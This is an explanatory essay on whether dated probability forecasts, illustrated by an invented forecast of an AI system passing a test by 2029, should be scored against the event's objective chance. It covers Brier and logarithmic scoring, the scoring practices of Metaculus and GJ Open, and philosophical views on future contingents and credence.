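# Should forecasts of future events be scored as claims about chance at a date?

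## What does a dated probability forecast claim?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible future event. Meteorologists have long made such forecasts about rain, and people now make them about elections, wars and the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Once the event has happened, or the time for it has run out, anyone can grade the forecast by working out how far the number was from the result. It is less clear what the forecaster claimed by giving the number, and what a grade should measure. On one view, the forecaster made a claim about the event's objective chance on the day of the forecast, and the ideal grade would compare the number with that chance.

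In an invented example, Ana and Ben forecast on 1 December 2026 whether an AI system will pass test M by 31 December 2029. Ana gives this a 30% probability and Ben gives it 10%. M can be any test with a clear pass mark. Ana and Ben have read the same news, and neither works at an AI laboratory.

### The forecast date and the deadline

The forecast date here is 1 December 2026, the day Ana and Ben made their forecasts and the date to which their probabilities apply. The deadline is 31 December 2029, the day by which a system must have passed M for the event to count. The deadline is part of the event, so moving it to 2031 would give Ana a different and more likely event to forecast. Changing the forecast date would leave the event the same, but Ana would be forecasting it from another point in time, with different facts already in the past.

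So she can say 30% in December 2026 and 60% in December 2027 without contradicting herself. She may have raised her forecast because a new system came within two points of the pass mark. Without such news she should have lowered it, because a year would have gone by with no pass. If she treats the chance of a pass as the same in every month, her 30% for the 37 months to the deadline falls to about 21% for the 25 months that remain.

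Objective chances also change over time, at least as people ordinarily think of them. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. At 11:49 the walker arrives, and from then on the chance is 100%. A question about the chance of this one event therefore has no single answer unless it specifies a time. Lewis thinks that people who omit the time usually mean the chance at the start of the interval. That reading works well enough for a labyrinth but badly for AI forecasts, which other people may repeat for years. A reader who comes across "30% by the end of 2029" in the middle of 2028 cannot tell whether the forecaster would still stand by it.

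### Three readings of "30%"

The date on a probability specifies when it holds, but not what sort of probability it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts, but cautions that the boundaries between them are not sharp and that some philosophers find at least one of them unintelligible. Ana's forecast means something different under each concept.

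On the confidence reading, Ana is reporting her credence, or degree of confidence in the proposition, from 0 to 1. Her report is true if she is 30% confident.

On the evidence reading, Ana is stating an evidential probability, which is the credence that a given body of evidence supports, regardless of who holds it. A geologist who calls a major Californian earthquake probable "in light of" the seismological data is also stating an evidential probability. On this reading, Ana can be sincere and still mistaken, because she may have misjudged how strongly the public record of AI progress supports a pass by 2029.

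On the chance reading, she is making a claim about the event's chance on 1 December 2026, meaning its objective probability then, independent of what anyone believes. For Lewis, a radioactive atom has such a chance of decaying within the year. Whether an AI milestone has one is disputed, as is whether a statement about 2029 is already true or false in 2026.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on the reading when forecasters lack an important fact. Suppose that on the forecast date a laboratory secretly has a finished system that handles M with ease, which it plans to submit in the spring. The chance of a pass by the deadline is then about 95%. Ana's report of her confidence is still true, and her statement about the evidence may well be right, provided "the evidence" means what outsiders had. Her claim about the chance is badly wrong, and Ben's is even further off. When the result comes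 out, someone who favours the evidence reading can call her forecast reasonable even though it missed, but someone who favours the chance reading has to say that she was mistaken on the day, though through no fault of her own.

*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, a philosophical paper on what chance statements mean, contains an argument against the confidence reading. In its example, one weather forecaster puts the probability of rain at 0.9 and another puts it at 0.8. If each were only reporting a private degree of belief, they would not be disagreeing, because the two numbers would describe two different people. Ana and Ben do seem to disagree, so "30%" apparently means more than "I am 30% confident". That seems right, but it does not single out the chance reading, because Ana and Ben could be disagreeing about what their shared evidence supports. The paper's own proposal brings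 the chance and evidence readings close together. It identifies the chances at a time with the credences that all the truths about the past and present would warrant. On that view, the chance reading is the evidence reading with the fullest possible evidence, including the facts about the secret laboratory.

Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, does not make clear whether a forecast states a belief or a chance. Its *Scores FAQ* says that good scoring rules reward "sincere beliefs", and a little later that the best score comes from predicting the "true probability". The FAQ uses the example of a fair die, where a sensible person's credence in a six and the chance of a six are both one in six. Switching between the two does no harm there, but it might with test M.

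### Scoring Ana and Ben

To score the forecasts, a grader needs a resolution, a later ruling, under stated criteria, on whether the event happened. Metaculus likens its resolution criteria to a legal contract. If the facts remain too uncertain or the question turns out to be defective, its administrators resolve the question as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled" and nobody receives a score. The exact deadline can also depend on the site's default time zone. Metaculus reads dates in Coordinated Universal Time unless the question states otherwise, whereas the default in GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the rules of the crowd-forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is Pacific Time. A system that passed M in California at eight in the evening on 31 December 2029 would therefore meet an end-of-2029 deadline on GJ Open but miss it on Metaculus.

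Write *f* for the forecast probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

(*f* − *x*)²

which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is ln *f* when *x* = 1 and ln(1 − *f*) when *x* = 0. It never rises above 0, and higher is better.

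| | Brier, a system passes | Brier, none passes | Log, a system passes | Log, none passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| Ben (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

Under both rules, Ana scores better if a system passes and Ben scores better if none does, but the margins are unequal. On the Brier score, Ben beats Ana by 0.08 if no system passes and loses to her by 0.32 if one does, so an onlooker whose credence in a pass is above 20% should expect Ana to score better. On the logarithmic score, the break-even point is about 19%.

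The Brier and logarithmic rules diverge for forecasts near 0 and 1. If a system passes, sceptics who said 1% and 0.1% get similar Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which Metaculus prevents by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus says it uses logarithmic scores because of their sensitivity to small probabilities, since it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences.

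Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over both possibilities, rain and no rain, so his score ran from 0 to 2. GJ Open still does this. Ana would get 0.98 or 0.18 there and Ben 1.62 or 0.02, twice the figures in the table and in the same order. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that a bad scoring system would lead forecasters to hedge or play the system instead of stating what they thought.

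A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Under such a rule a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their actual credence. Suppose that Ana's credence is 0.3. If she reports *f*, the Brier score that she expects is

0.3(1 − *f*)² + 0.7*f*²

This comes to 0.21 if she reports 0.30, and to 0.25 if she reports 0.10 or 0.50. The slope of the expression is 2(*f* − 0.3), so the only minimum is at 0.30. The logarithmic score is also proper. Metaculus considers a "naive" score that looks just as natural but is not proper. It equals the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. Ana would expect a score of 0.58 if she reported 30% and 0.70 if she reported 0%, so she would do best to report that a pass is impossible.

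The 0.3 and 0.7 in these sums are Ana's credences. The sums don't include the chance of a pass, so a scoring rule can be proper whether or not AI milestones have chances.

### Three proposals

Scoring forecasts as claims about chance at a date involves several things, and someone can accept some of them and reject the rest.

One proposal is only that every forecast should include the date it was made. Someone who thinks objective chance is a confused idea can accept this, because credences and evidence both change over time.

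Another proposal is that Ana should try to state the event's chance on 1 December 2026, and that her forecast is better the closer it comes to that chance. This is a view about what makes a forecast successful, so someone could hold it and also admit that nobody will ever find out what the chance was.

The most demanding proposal is to replace outcome scoring, which measures a forecast's distance from what happened, with chance scoring, which measures its distance from the event's chance on the forecast date. If a grader could establish that the chance on 1 December 2026 was 20%, Ana and Ben would each be off by 0.1 and would tie with a squared error of 0.01, whatever happened by 2029. Under outcome scoring, one of them would score better. But a grader needs a figure for the chance to use chance scoring, and believing that chance is the right target does not provide one.

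### How platforms score forecasts that change

The big forecasting platforms already date forecasts routinely. Metaculus and GJ Open both let people revise a forecast while a question is open. Both platforms carry each forecast forward until the next revision and weight it by how long it stood.

As of August 2026, Metaculus averages scores over every instant between a question's opening and its scheduled close. Its Baseline score rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% scores 0 points and a perfect forecast scores 100. Ana's 30% would score −74 if a system passes and about +49 if none does, and Ben's 10% would score −232 or +85. In the site's example, a question stays open for five days and resolves "Yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day (0 points), says 40% on the second (−32), moves to 70% for two days (+49 each) and ends at 80% (+68). The average over all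 five days, including the second day's loss, is +27.

According to its August 2023 FAQ, GJ Open computes a Brier score for each day a person has an active forecast, then averages those scores. For its leaderboards, it subtracts the average of the crowd's median daily scores from the person's average and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days the person was active. A negative result means the person did better than the crowd.

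Questions with a deadline complicate scoring because they can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at the deadline. When a question resolves early, Metaculus fills the remaining days up to the scheduled close with scores of zero, and forecasters who were right sometimes wonder why their scores are so small. The zeros keep the score proper, which means that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting their true credences. Suppose that Ana forecasts once a year for three years and starts with a credence of 10% in a pass at the end of each year, or 30% in all. If the average stopped at resolution, her first forecast would make up all of it after a pass in the first year, half after a pass in the second, and a third otherwise. That forecast would count most when a pass came early, so her best opening report would be 44%. With the zeros included, it always counts for a third, and her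 best opening report is 30%. GJ Open generally closes "by" questions as soon as the event occurs, so its plain daily average seems open to the same distortion.

Metaculus says it scores each day "as a separate question", but all those questions have the same answer. If a system passes M in time, Ana's 30% forecast from December 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.49 and her 60% forecast from December 2027 gets 0.16. If no system does, the scores are 0.09 and 0.36. GJ Open describes the Brier score as roughly a forecast's distance from the truth, where the truth is the outcome, coded as 1 if a system passes and 0 if none does. Neither site tries to establish the chance of a pass on either day.

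## Is a forecast already true or false when it is made?

If a forecast's score is its distance from the truth, one can ask whether that truth was already there on the forecast date. That depends on the status of a plain prediction:

P: An AI system will pass test M by 31 December 2029.

Ana gives P a probability of 30% but doesn't assert it. Suppose a third person, Cara, flatly asserts P on the same day. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a statement like Cara's is already true or false when someone makes it.

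### The sea battle

In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle considers a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* reconstructs his reasoning as follows. If "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true today, it is already settled that the fleets will fight, so the battle is necessary. If the statement is false today, the battle is impossible. But the battle is neither necessary nor impossible, so the statement is neither true nor false.

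Aristotle thinks that nothing yet makes the statement "there will be a battle tomorrow" true or false. His reason is not that nobody knows what the fleets will do. Even if nobody knows whether there was a battle yesterday, the statement that there was one is still true or false because of what happened.

P is a future contingent if, on the forecast date, it is not yet determined whether there will be a pass. Someone who thinks the laws of nature and the state of the world in December 2026 already fix the result will say that P is simply true or false. The puzzle arises for people who think either result is still possible.

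This question involves two logical principles that are easy to confuse. Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Excluded middle is the principle that "*p* or not *p*" is true for every statement *p*. Aristotle seems to give up bivalence but keep excluded middle. In his example, there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, but neither outcome is necessary on its own.

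Two short arguments show why keeping one without the other is awkward. One goes from bivalence to fatalism, the doctrine that everything is either necessary or impossible, given the past and present:

1. P is either true or false.
2. If P is true, a pass by the deadline is necessary.
3. If P is false, a pass by the deadline is impossible.
4. So a pass is either necessary or impossible.

The other goes from excluded middle to bivalence:

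1. Either a system will pass by the deadline or none will.
2. If a system will pass, then P is true.
3. If none will, then P is false.
4. So P is either true or false.

Together, the two arguments lead from a truism to fatalism. Anyone who thinks that M could still go either way has to reject one of their premises or inferences.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz rejected the truism. His logic has a third value, "indeterminate", and an "or" statement with two indeterminate halves is itself indeterminate. He could not count all such statements as true, because in his logic the values of the halves fix the value of the whole. "There will be a sea battle or it will rain" would then also be true whenever both halves were indeterminate, which is plainly wrong. Rejecting the truism has a serious drawback, though, because someone with no idea how AI will develop can still be sure that a system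 either will or won't pass M by the deadline. The four views below mostly try to avoid this drawback.

### A tree of possible futures

If the future is open, nothing yet settles which of several possible futures will come about. Philosophers often picture this as a tree, whose trunk is everything that has happened up to 1 December 2026. A realistic tree would have countless branches, but this one has three. On branch A, a system passes M in March 2028. On branch B, systems fall short until one passes in October 2029. On branch C, the best system is still two points below the pass mark at the deadline, and none passes until 2031. A history is a complete path through the tree, including the trunk.

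The branches stand for ways things could go, given the past and the laws of nature. Todd (2021) warns in *The Open Future* against confusing them with the parallel worlds in some interpretations of quantum mechanics.

P is true on A and B and false on C. The tree loses branches as time passes. If March 2028 ends without a pass, A is ruled out. If a system does pass that month, only histories with a pass remain, so P is settled as true 21 months before the deadline. P can't be settled as false while a pass before the deadline is still possible.

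Suppose that things in fact go along branch B. What was the status of P when Cara asserted it?

### Four answers

William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher, held that one of the possible futures is the one that will actually happen. On the view now called Ockhamism, a prediction is true if it is true in that future. B turns out to be the actual future, so P was already true on 1 December 2026, although nobody could have known it. Ockhamists keep both bivalence and excluded middle. They avoid fatalism by denying that a true prediction comes true necessarily, since P was true in the actual future but not in every possible one.

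Nothing about the world in December 2026, including the laws of nature, determines that things will follow B rather than C. To pick out B, Ockhamists therefore seem to need an extra fact about the future that doesn't depend on anything in the present. They can reply that P was true because of what happened in October 2029, just as a statement about last year is true because of what happened last year. People who think that future times exist in the way that distant places do can easily accept this reply. Todd assumes that future times don't exist in that way, and says that he is not arguing for this assumption.

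Todd is the main current defender of the view that future contingents are all false. Arthur Prior put forward a version in the 1950s and 1960s and called it "Peircean" after the philosopher C. S. Peirce. On Prior's version, "will" means "will in every possible future". P was therefore false on 1 December 2026, given branch C. The sceptic's prediction, "No system will pass M by 31 December 2029", was also false, given branches A and B.

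If both predictions are false, excluded middle seems to fail. Todd answers that the negation of P is "It is not the case that a system will pass", which is true and differs from the sceptic's prediction that none will pass. He argues that people confuse the two because they normally assume there is one actual future. Similarly, people who say "I don't believe it will rain" usually mean that they believe it won't, though someone with no opinion could also say it truthfully. Todd therefore keeps both bivalence and excluded middle, but he has to say that "Either a system will pass by the deadline or none will" is false when both halves are read as predictions.

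Richmond Thomason developed a different approach, called supervaluationism, in 1970. On his account, "it will happen" is true on a history if it happens later on that history. A prediction is true outright if it is true on every history that is still possible, false outright if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On the forecast date, P was therefore neither true nor false, and neither was the sceptic's prediction. But "Either a system will pass by the deadline or none will" was true, because one half or the other is true on each history. The account thus keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence, and it allows an "or" statement to be true when neither half is.

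Todd doubts that supervaluationists can do without an actual future. In *On The Open Future*, he points out that if everyone in a room is a Texan, you can infer that the US President is a Texan, but only if the President is in the room. Likewise, he thinks, checking every possible future tells you what will happen only if one of them is the future that will come about. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, replies that supervaluationists reject an actual future just as firmly as Todd does. In his account, they bring in "every possible future" in the rule for when a whole statement is true, rather than in the meaning of "will".

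Some philosophers accept what Todd thinks supervaluationists are committed to. In *Assertion and the Future*, Besson and Hattiangadi describe a view on which P is already either true or false and exactly one branch will become actual, but it is indeterminate which one.

MacFarlane's own view is relativist: the truth of a prediction also depends on when someone assesses it. Cara's statement of P on 1 December 2026 is neither true nor false when assessed that day, because all three branches are still possible, but it is true when assessed after October 2029. MacFarlane adds a rule about retraction. As Besson and Hattiangadi paraphrase it, a speaker ought to retract an earlier assertion only if it isn't true when considered from both the original occasion and the present one. On branch B, Cara has nothing to retract in 2030.

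The table follows P along branch B.

| View | Is P true on 1 December 2026? | Has P come true by 31 December 2029? | Asked on 31 December 2030: was P true on 1 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ockhamism | Yes, though nobody can know it | Yes | Yes |
| All-false view | No, it is false | Yes | No, it was false |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | Yes | Yes in the everyday sense, but not by the theory's own test |
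| Relativism | Neither true nor false | Yes | Yes, as assessed from 2030 |

### "You were right"

The best evidence that a forecast can already be true when it is made comes from how people talk afterwards. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob has bet on a horse called Frisco, and Rob tells him mid-race that Frisco will win. Both men believe that Frisco could still lose. Frisco wins, and Bob exclaims, "You were right! It was true!" He still believes that Frisco could have lost. In 2030, people would say the same kind of thing to Cara.

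Behind this way of talking lies a principle that Todd and Rabern, in *Future Contingents and the Logic of Temporal Omniscience*, call Retro-closure: if something is so, then it was earlier the case that it would be so. In symbols, for any length of time *n*,

*p* → Was*ₙ* Will*ₙ* *p*

Thomason thought that inferences like this one are logically valid: there is space travel now, so it was the case that space travel would come about.

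Retro-closure follows directly from Ockhamism. Supervaluationists can accept it too, which is surprising given that they deny that P was true in 2026. Todd and Rabern show how. By 31 December 2029, every history still possible includes the pass of October 2029. On each of these histories, the pass comes after 1 December 2026, so "It was the case that a system would pass" is true on all of them and therefore true. In December 2026, however, branch C is still possible, so P is not true then.

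It follows that the past changes in a sense. In 2026 it wasn't true that Cara's prediction was correct, but in 2030 it is true that her prediction was correct. Todd and Rabern grant that this is less strange than it sounds, since nothing about Cara in 2026 has to change. Being correct is a relation between what she said and what happened three years later.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the racecourse example against supervaluationism, because on that theory Rob's statement was neither true nor false when he made it. MacFarlane replies that "true" has two uses. In the everyday use, once a system has passed M, we can say that what Cara said was true. Theorists use "true" to describe a statement's status when it was made, and in that use Cara's 2026 statement is still neither true nor false, even after a system has passed M. Under MacFarlane's relativism, the theorist's answer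 can change too.

Todd rejects Retro-closure. He holds that P was false in December 2026 and that what happened in October 2029 did not change that. So he has to say, even while a sea battle is raging, that yesterday's prediction of it was false. MacFarlane finds this "hard to swallow". In his *Précis of The Open Future* (2024), which includes replies to critics, Todd agrees that this is an unwelcome consequence of his view but thinks it is less serious than it looks. He argues that nobody could properly demand that Cara retract her prediction, because they would first have to prove that there was no brute fact about the future in 2026, and no observation could prove that. This explains why Cara can stand by her prediction, but not why it seems to have been true.

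His other defence is better. According to Green (2023), in a review of *The Open Future*, Todd points out that people can say a successful prediction *came* true instead of saying it *was* true, and a prediction can come true without having been true from the start. That fits forecasting well enough, since people naturally say that a forecast "came true".

Green also objects that someone can predict a battle without using "will", by saying "Turkey and Russia wage a sea battle on January 2, 2050". A dated forecast can take the same form, as in "A system passes M by 31 December 2029". If that statement was false in December 2026, then "It is not the case that a system passes M by 31 December 2029" was true. This negation sounds just like the sceptic's prediction, and on branch B it would have to be true until October 2029 and false afterwards. Todd replies that dated statements of this kind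 either report a plan or schedule, like a fixture list, or contain an unspoken "will". Bare ones, such as "The coin lands heads on the 18th", do sound odd unless the speaker has already announced a prediction. But a forecasting site presents its statements as predictions, so Todd has to say that they contain the hidden "will". He then also has to rely on his distinction between denying that a system will pass and predicting that none will, which is hard to hear.

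### Can the future be open and Retro-closure hold?

Todd and Rabern argue that we can't, without trouble, say both that a forecast isn't yet true when it is made and that, if the event happens, the forecast was true all along (Retro-closure). They consider a hypothetical omniscient being who believes exactly what is the case. In December 2026, this being has to say that it anticipates neither a pass by the deadline nor the lack of one. If the pass happens, Retro-closure requires the being to say in 2030 that it had anticipated the pass all along. Todd and Rabern think this is a problem because, even if a prediction can become correct later, someone either holds a belief on a given day or doesn't.

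MacFarlane replies that the omniscient being should decline to answer in 2026, because what it believes isn't yet settled either. Alternatively, omniscience might require knowing only what is settled, much as Aquinas took omnipotence to cover only what is possible. MacFarlane adds that the principle that today's beliefs can't depend on tomorrow's events is a substantial philosophical claim and doesn't follow from the meaning of "will".

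In *Future Contingents, Openness, and the Possibility of Omniscience*, Todd replies with the example of a coin that has landed at random 10,000 times. He finds it absurd that the being could truthfully report after each toss that it had foreseen the result, yet could say nothing before the next toss about how the coin would land.

Todd then makes the same point about ordinary people instead of an omniscient being. Suppose that in December 2026 Ben believes neither that a system will pass by the deadline nor that none will. If P is neither true nor false, there is no truth for Ben to miss, so he isn't ignorant. In 2030, Retro-closure implies that a pass was already coming in December 2026. Ben didn't know that, so he was ignorant then, even though everyone agreed at the time that he wasn't. Todd calls this revisionist history. He concludes that people who want an open future should give up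 Retro-closure, and that those who want Retro-closure should become Ockhamists.

Todd thinks the best option for supervaluationists and relativists is to say that Ben was ignorant from the start, because either a system will pass and he doesn't know it, or none will and he doesn't know that. He objects that an open future was supposed to protect us from the charge of ignorance, since nobody can know in advance how an undetermined process will turn out. This objection seems minor for forecasting, because forecasters already think of themselves as not knowing the outcome, and they can't be faulted for ignorance that nobody could have avoided. The logical dispute continues, and *Retro-Closure Principle and Omniscience* (De Florio and Frigerio, 2023) proposes a system in which future contingents are untrue, Retro-closure holds and an omniscient being is still possible.

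### What a scorer can say

A grader can still score the forecast, whichever of the four views is right. By 31 December 2029, the question is whether a system *has* passed M, and all four views allow the answer yes on branch B. The grader then sets *x* to 1, and Ana's 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49.

For an Ockhamist, resolving a question reveals whether the claim being forecast was already true, so Ana's forecast was already 0.7 away from the truth on 1 December 2026, and Ben's was 0.9 away. Someone could say in the middle of 2027 that one of them had already made the better forecast, but that nobody yet knew which.

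On Todd's view, resolution records something new, that a system has passed. The score measures the forecast's distance from that outcome, not from anything that was true on the forecast date. A grader who used P's truth value in December 2026 would have to treat 0% as the perfect forecast, because on this view P was false then, even though a system later passed. This suggests that Todd will find it hard to explain why anyone should have given P a probability above zero.

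A supervaluationist can say in 2030 that the pass was going to happen, but not that *x* had a value when Ana made her forecast. For a relativist, whether *x* had a value then depends on when the grader speaks. On this view, there is no truth in 2027 to compare Ana's number with, but a grader speaking in 2030 or later can correctly say that her number was 0.7 away from the truth all along.

All of this concerns P, but on the chance reading, Ana's "30%" is a statement about how things stood on 1 December 2026, so it could be true or false that day even if P was neither. Todd's view allows such statements. Green reports that Todd suggests people could replace much of their talk about what will happen with talk about present tendencies. For example, someone who says that it will rain tomorrow because the chance of rain is 90% could state the chance instead. So a person who believes in an open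 future, and who wants a forecast to be judged against something that already existed on its date, has a reason to judge it against the chance, provided that a pass of test M had a chance on that date.

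## If a forecast is not yet true, why give it any probability?

Ana gives a probability of 30% to P, the statement that an AI system will pass test M by 31 December 2029. If P is not yet true when she does so, it is unclear what she is 30% confident of. People don't normally have any confidence in a statement they know is untrue.

Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, turns this worry into two arguments against philosophers who, like supervaluationists, keep excluded middle but hold that P is neither true nor false on the forecast date. He argues that anyone certain that P and not-P (the prediction that no system will pass by the deadline) both lack truth values should have credence 0 in each. He finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to deny that future contingents lack truth values.

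### Two routes to zero

The simpler argument starts from the rule that people should believe only what is true. Someone with misleading evidence can break this rule blamelessly, but there is still something wrong with their belief. To extend the rule to degrees of belief, Williams adapts work by the philosopher James M. Joyce. Let *b*(*p*) be a person's credence in *p*, and let *t*(*p*) be 1 if *p* is true and 0 otherwise. The inaccuracy of the credence is

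|*t*(*p*) − *b*(*p*)|

and people should make it as small as they can.

Ana's credences are 0.3 in P and 0.7 in not-P. If neither statement is true, *t* is 0 for both, and her total inaccuracy is |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.7| = 1. Someone with credence 0 in both has a total of 0, which is perfect. Ana still does worse if the differences are squared, as in the Brier score, because her total is 0.58 and the other person's is 0. The totals are the same on Todd's view, where P and not-P are both false.

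Joyce assumed that every statement is true or false, so Williams extends the measure beyond its original use. He accepts that defenders of truth-value gaps could reject this extension. They would then need to give another account of how truth bears on degrees of belief.

His other argument doesn't need the measure. If the sentence "P, and P is not true" were true, both halves would be true, so P would be both true and not true. The sentence can therefore never be true. This makes it inconsistent on a common definition, by which a conclusion follows from premises if their truth guarantees its truth.

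Normally one could infer that the negation of an inconsistent sentence is a logical truth. That would rule out truth-value gaps, so their defenders have to restrict this kind of inference. Williams thinks they can do so at little cost, but he finds the effect on credence harder to live with. He relies on a principle that links logic to probability: in a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is never more than the improbabilities of the premises added together. "P" and "P is not true" jointly entail "P, and P is not true", so

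[1 − Pr(P)] + [1 − Pr(P is not true)] ≥ 1 − Pr(P, and P is not true)

An inconsistent sentence has probability 0, which makes the right-hand side 1. Rearranging gives

Pr(P) ≤ 1 − Pr(P is not true)

Anyone certain that P is not true must therefore give it probability 0, and the same goes for not-P. Someone who is only 80% confident that both statements lack truth values can give each at most 20%, so Ana's 70% for not-P would be too high.

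Williams applies the same reasoning to evidential probability. If people know that P is neither true nor false, their evidence supports neither P nor not-P. This is a problem for both the confidence reading and the evidence reading of Ana's forecast.

### Why zero seems absurd

"P or not-P" is still a logical truth and has probability 1, although each half has probability 0. That breaks the ordinary laws of probability, but Williams doesn't think this is fatal. Mathematicians have developed "belief functions" that can give an "or" statement more weight than its two halves combined. He also sees the appeal of assigning zeros when a word is vague. If a man is borderline bald, one might reasonably put no confidence in "he is bald" and none in "he is not bald".

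Forecasts are different because people have independent ways of telling what their credences should be. If someone knows that a fair coin in mid-air has a 50% chance of landing heads, it seems compelling that their credence in heads should be 0.5. A credence of 0 in both heads and tails would ignore the chance they know.

Betting gives another reason to assign probabilities to forecasts that are not yet true. Williams compares two bets on ten tosses of a fair coin. One pays 1 if every toss lands heads, and the other pays 1 if at least one lands tails. Anyone sensible would pay far more for the second bet. The standard explanation is that people weight each payoff by their credence in the outcome, which makes the bets worth about 0.001 and 0.999. If their credence in both outcomes were 0, both bets would be worth nothing and the preference would be inexplicable.

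The same problem arises with test M. One ticket could pay a dollar if a system passes by the deadline, and another could pay a dollar if none does. Someone who gives both outcomes zero probability should value each ticket at nothing, even though holding both guarantees a dollar.

### Forecasting as a kind of fiction

Defenders of gaps could grant that nobody should believe P to any degree, but say that Ana has a different attitude to it, which Williams calls "opining". Her opinions would guide her bets and match the chances she knows, but would not be judged by whether they are true. Ana would believe that P lacks a truth value, but she could not also hold this as an opinion without making her opinions inconsistent, so she would leave it aside when forecasting.

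Williams compares this to saying that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. People know that Holmes never existed, but they aren't free to say that he lived in Paris. In the same way, Ana's forecast could be about what happens according to the fiction that there is a single future.

He has several doubts. One concerns sentences such as "The coin landed heads yesterday and will land heads again tomorrow". People believe the first half and have only an opinion about the second, so their attitude to the whole is unclear. Another concerns forecasts that a question will still be open at some later date. Ana might predict that in June 2029 it will still be an open question whether a system will pass in time, but the fiction of a single future doesn't allow for open questions.

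His most serious doubt is about what is true in the fiction. For a fair coin, people would need a credence of 0.5 in "In the fiction of a single future, the coin lands heads". Lewis proposed that something is true in a fiction if it would be the case were the fiction told as known fact. The question is then whether the coin would land heads if there were a single future. On Lewis's theory of "would" statements, the answer is no, because worlds where it lands heads and worlds where it lands tails are equally similar to ours, so the right credence would be close to 0. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, one of these worlds is the most similar, but it is indeterminate which. The "would" statement then has no truth value either, and the argument that the fiction was supposed to avoid again leads to a credence of 0.

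Williams admits that another account of fiction might do better. He prefers to call future contingents indeterminate without calling them neither true nor false. That leaves room for the view that P already has a truth value, but it is indeterminate which one.

### A share of the possible futures

One could also keep Ana's attitude and change what it is about. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting*, Seymour defends an open future and, like Todd, takes "will" to mean "will in every possible future". On this view, when someone bets on the racehorse Seabiscuit, "Seabiscuit will win" is not true before the race, even if he has a 70% chance of winning.

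Seymour suggests two ways the 70% could be a truth about the present. It could mean that Seabiscuit wins in 70% of the possible futures. Or it could mean that in every possible future, the probability that Seabiscuit would win was 70% at the time of speaking. The second reading has the same structure as the chance reading of Ana's forecast, with one date for the probability and a later one for the event. It can already be true because all the possible futures share the same past.

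The version about shares works only if the futures have weights. In the tree with branches A, B and C, P comes true on A and B, so simply counting branches would give P a probability of 67%, however improbable A and B were. Splitting C into two branches, with a pass in 2031 on one and in 2032 on the other, would lower that to 50%. The obvious weights are the chances of the branches, and using them makes Seymour's reply a form of the chance reading.

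### The world's tendencies

In a passage of *The Open Future* that MacFarlane quotes, Todd similarly distinguishes the probability of the claim that it will rain tomorrow from the probability of rain tomorrow. On his view, the claim is false, so it has negligible probability at most. But the world may still have a strong tendency to produce rain, and people are describing that tendency when they say that it will probably rain.

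Someone who believes in an open future and adopts the chance reading seems to need to distinguish the chance of a pass from the chance that P is true on the forecast date. On the gap view, it was already settled on 1 December 2026 that P was not true. If chances belonged to statements and obeyed Williams's principle, "P is not true" would therefore have had chance 1 that day, and P would have had chance 0. Ana's 30% has to be the chance of a pass instead.

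MacFarlane has three objections to Todd's proposal. The most immediate is that Todd has to accept sentences that sound incoherent, such as "It is not the case that a system will pass M, but one probably will". Fabrizio Cariani (2023), in his review of the book, calls this objection devastating and thinks nothing can make such sentences acceptable.

MacFarlane's next objection is that if "will probably" doesn't combine the ordinary meanings of "will" and "probably", it must be an idiom like "kick the bucket". We should then expect to meet people who understand both words but not the phrase, and he doubts we would. The proposal also doesn't explain how we understand "It's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", where a single "likely" covers the past and the future. In a related example from Cariani, you have promised to collect a friend on 1 August 2025, but you have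 lost track of the date and don't know whether that day has passed. You then can't tell whether your promise concerns a proposition or one of the world's tendencies.

MacFarlane also complains that tendencies are "too objective". Someone can have credence 0.5 in heads without estimating that the coin has a 50% tendency to land heads, either because they think the result of the toss is already determined or because they think the coin may be biased but don't know which way.

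In *Précis of The Open Future*, Todd concedes that tendencies are at best the objective part of the story. He calls the credence problem terrible and says he doesn't really know how to solve it. His main defence is that other philosophers face the same problem. For example, nobody ever offered a man called Curley a bribe. Lewis would say that "Curley would have taken it" and "Curley would have refused it" are both false, because the choice would have been free and undetermined. But if Curley had often taken similar bribes, it seems more likely than not that he would have taken this one. Todd argues that calling a "would" claim false but likely sounds no worse than calling a "will" claim false but likely, as he does. He adds that sentences combining claims about the past with claims about what would have happened raise the same difficulty with grammar. He thinks that a solution for "would"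 will also work for "will".

This shows that Todd is not alone, but it doesn't explain what Ana is doing when she says 30%. The cases also differ, because nobody will ever find out what Curley would have done, but by the end of 2029 people will know whether a system has passed M.

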